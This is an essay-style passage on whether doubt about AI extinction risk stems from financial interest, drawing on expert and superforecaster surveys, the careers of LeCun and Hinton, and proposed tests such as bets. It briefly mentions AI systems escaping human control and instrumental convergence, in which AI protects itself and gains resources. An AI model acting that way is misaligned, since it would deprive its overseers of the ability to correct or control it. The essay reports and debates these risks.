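Most of Yampolskiy's explanations for skepticism don't involve money. Some skeptics are commentators with no training in the subject. Others are experts in the wrong field, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. Members of skeptics' societies doubt most dramatic claims by habit. Many critics have not read the literature, or have met only weak versions of the argument. Yampolskiy also mentions optimism bias (thinking that bad things are less likely to happen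 to oneself) and cites Seth Baum's suggestion that people may resist the idea of a machine that would make them feel inferior.

All of these explanations assume that the skeptic is mistaken. Yampolskiy defines denial of AI risk as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, which leaves little room for someone who has read the arguments carefully and found them weak. His own career also depends on people taking the danger seriously, so a skeptic could make much the same argument about his reputation and funding.

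Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's (2023) follow-up, *AI Risk Skepticism*, shows how hard it is to keep motive out of such a discussion. In the introduction to this survey of skeptical arguments, they say they will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but a few pages later they say they cannot in good faith comment on whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive. The second statement fits their evidence better, because that evidence consists of published arguments.

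### Doubt among people without a stake

If interest were the main cause of skepticism, skepticism should be uncommon among people without a stake. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of researchers with company ties and 60% of those without put the risk of catastrophe below 10%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, three quarters of the skeptics with company ties (60 of every 80) would have been skeptics without those ties. Attributing the skepticism of all of them to interest would therefore be wrong in most cases.

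Doubt about AI risk is older than the present boom. In 2009 a panel convened by the main American association of AI researchers reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The panel, as quoted by Yampolskiy, expressed "overall skepticism" about this and about a large-scale loss of control. There was far less money in AI then, so share prices can't explain the panel's skepticism, though its members did have reputations in the field to protect.

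The most detailed large survey, conducted by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, covered 2,778 AI researchers. Kestin and Soares report that on one version of the question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Answers varied with the wording. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so roughly half or more gave a lower figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that individual answers ranged from effectively zero to near certainty.

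AI researchers are a poor comparison group because most of them have some stake in AI. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, are a better one because most have no obvious professional interest in AI. They were more skeptical than AI experts in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the experts' was 3%.

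In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Much of the remaining disagreement was about how fast the world would change, and the skeptics thought very bad outcomes from AI were much more likely over the next thousand years than by 2100. Nobody had assigned the participants a side or paid them to defend one, yet they ended up almost as far apart as they began. It is therefore only weak evidence of a hidden interest when a skeptic hears the arguments and doesn't change their mind.

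Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to look for the cause of such disagreements, and published the results in early 2025. The experts fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from protecting themselves and gaining resources. The experts who were least concerned also knew the fewest concepts of this kind.

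This fits Yampolskiy's point about critics who haven't read the literature, and it offers an explanation of skepticism that doesn't involve money. The cause could also run the other way, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Interest could still contribute indirectly, if researchers with a stake avoid reading things that might worry them. A test of that would compare people with and without a stake who had read the same material.

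These results are dated, because the researchers surveyed in 2023 answered before AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Kestin and Soares say happened more than a decade ahead of forecasters' predictions. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Favouring a slowdown is different from thinking extinction is likely, since someone might want to slow down because of jobs or cyberattacks. But the result makes it harder to claim that people who earn their living from AI believe whatever would speed it up.

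Some of the highest estimates of extinction risk from AI come from current and former employees of the leading companies. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date.

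Doubters outside the industry are still easy to find. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (September 2026), the journalist Shendruk argued that extinction probabilities have no data behind them and distract from what is really going on. She asks her newsletter's readers for support, so a popular column might earn her something, but by that standard hardly any writer is free of a conflict of interest.

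The general public is another possible comparison group. In a US poll the same month, about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At most a third, then, thought the risk was small or weren't sure. That would still be tens of millions of adults, few of whom can have much to gain from Nvidia's sales. But polls are a crude measure of such beliefs. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and about one in 15 million when it asked for odds of one in some number.

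### LeCun after Meta and Hinton after Google

A change of employer looks like a natural experiment, because an opinion that depended on a company's money should weaken once the money stops.

Yann LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and left at the end of 2025. While there, he was one of the best-known doubters of AI catastrophe, and in 2023 he called the idea that AI might take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* compares experts' predictions of when human-level AI will arrive and lists him as the most skeptical, with a date of 2040 to 2050 or later. His stated view did not noticeably shift after he left Meta, and he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction.

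This counts against the theory that LeCun was only saying what Meta wanted. It does little to weaken the theory that interests shaped his belief, because he left to run another AI company, AMI Labs. AMI Labs is trying to build AI by a different route from the large language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so its investors may like to hear that those models will never become dangerously intelligent. But LeCun was already saying this before AMI Labs existed, and he may have founded the company because he believed it. His reputation has also rested on neural networks since the 1980s, so anyone looking for an opinion he held before he had any stake would have to go back to his student days.

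Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, seems at first to show the opposite. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google after ten years there, and he then became one of the most prominent people warning that AI could escape human control. A reader comparing his statements from 2020 and 2024 might conclude that Google's money had kept him from worrying.

Hinton's own account, however, is that he changed his mind while Google was still paying him. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but revised that view as the new language models improved. He then left so that he could talk about the danger without considering how it affected Google, though he also said that the company had acted very responsibly. In 2015, while working there, he had already told a writer for the *New Yorker* that he expected political systems to use AI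 to terrorise people.

His account may be incomplete. He was 75, and someone about to retire has less reason to resist an unwelcome conclusion, even while still being paid. The timing of his departure doesn't show whether this influenced him or whether, more simply, the technology had impressed him. Many people who did not change jobs also became more worried that spring.

Hearing the arguments can have a similar effect even when a person's interests don't change. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. That rise is nearly as big as the gap between opposing debaters, although the audience had gained no stake in the subject. However, they had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and some may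 have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Someone who leaves a company and spends the next year among people who worry about AI will hear many such talks.

People who leave in protest are a biased sample for another reason. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. If worried employees are more likely to leave, former employees will be more worried than current ones even if working at a company doesn't change anyone's beliefs. A fairer test would collect dated statements from everyone who joined or left an AI company in a given year, and compare their changes of view with those of similar people who didn't change jobs over the same months.

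### Observations that separate the hypotheses

Some observations about a skeptic are more likely under one of the three hypotheses than under the others. The table gives rough expectations for someone with a stake in AI seeming safe.

| Observation | Insincere | Sincere and independent | Sincere but interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed the doubt before having the stake | Less likely | Likely | Less likely |
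| Says things that damage the stake | Unlikely | Likely | Less likely |
| Makes a costly bet on the doubt | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Changes view after unwelcome evidence | Unlikely | Likely | Less likely |

A dated statement of a belief from before the person had a financial stake is the best evidence that the stake did not create the belief, though the stake may still have sustained it. The belief may also have led the person to acquire the stake. For example, an investor who has always thought AI would be safe and profitable will buy AI shares, and ten years later a critic will find a large shareholder who says that AI is safe.

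Treating a statement against interest as evidence of sincerity requires knowing what the speaker's interest is. Williams's 70% might hurt OpenAI by inviting regulation, or help it if, as some critics think, talk of doom sells AI. The clearest cases come from people whose work depends on AI being dangerous. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said there was about a 90% chance that things would go well by default, a figure that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite as an example of misplaced confidence. Shah's estimate gave donors less reason to fund research like his, which is good evidence that he believed it.

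Bets can show whether a skeptic is lying, but not whether a sincere skeptic's belief follows interest. Bets about the end of the world are also hard to design, since nobody could collect their winnings afterward. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts the danger, got around this by paying the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. That is a decent return, about 5.5% a year after inflation. Caplan gave up little by taking the bet, because $100 is a small sum for an economist and his savings would be worthless anyway if the world ended. A large bet on something that will happen sooner, such as whether an AI system will escape its developer's control by a certain date, would reveal more about what a skeptic expects.

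The most promising way to tell the two kinds of sincere skeptic apart is to look at how they respond to new evidence. Someone whose interest shapes his beliefs should accept reassuring results quickly and find fault with alarming ones, while an independent skeptic should treat both alike, though he may reasonably give little weight to a single test. A researcher would need a skeptic's forecasts from before and after several results, some reassuring and some alarming. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that could supply such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 to question the same experts repeatedly about AI, and in the first three rounds the experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

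The same test applies to people who warn about AI. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. An alarming year had made him more alarmed, but both an independent forecaster and an interested one would probably have reported the same change. It would be more revealing to see how far his estimate falls after a year of reassuring results.
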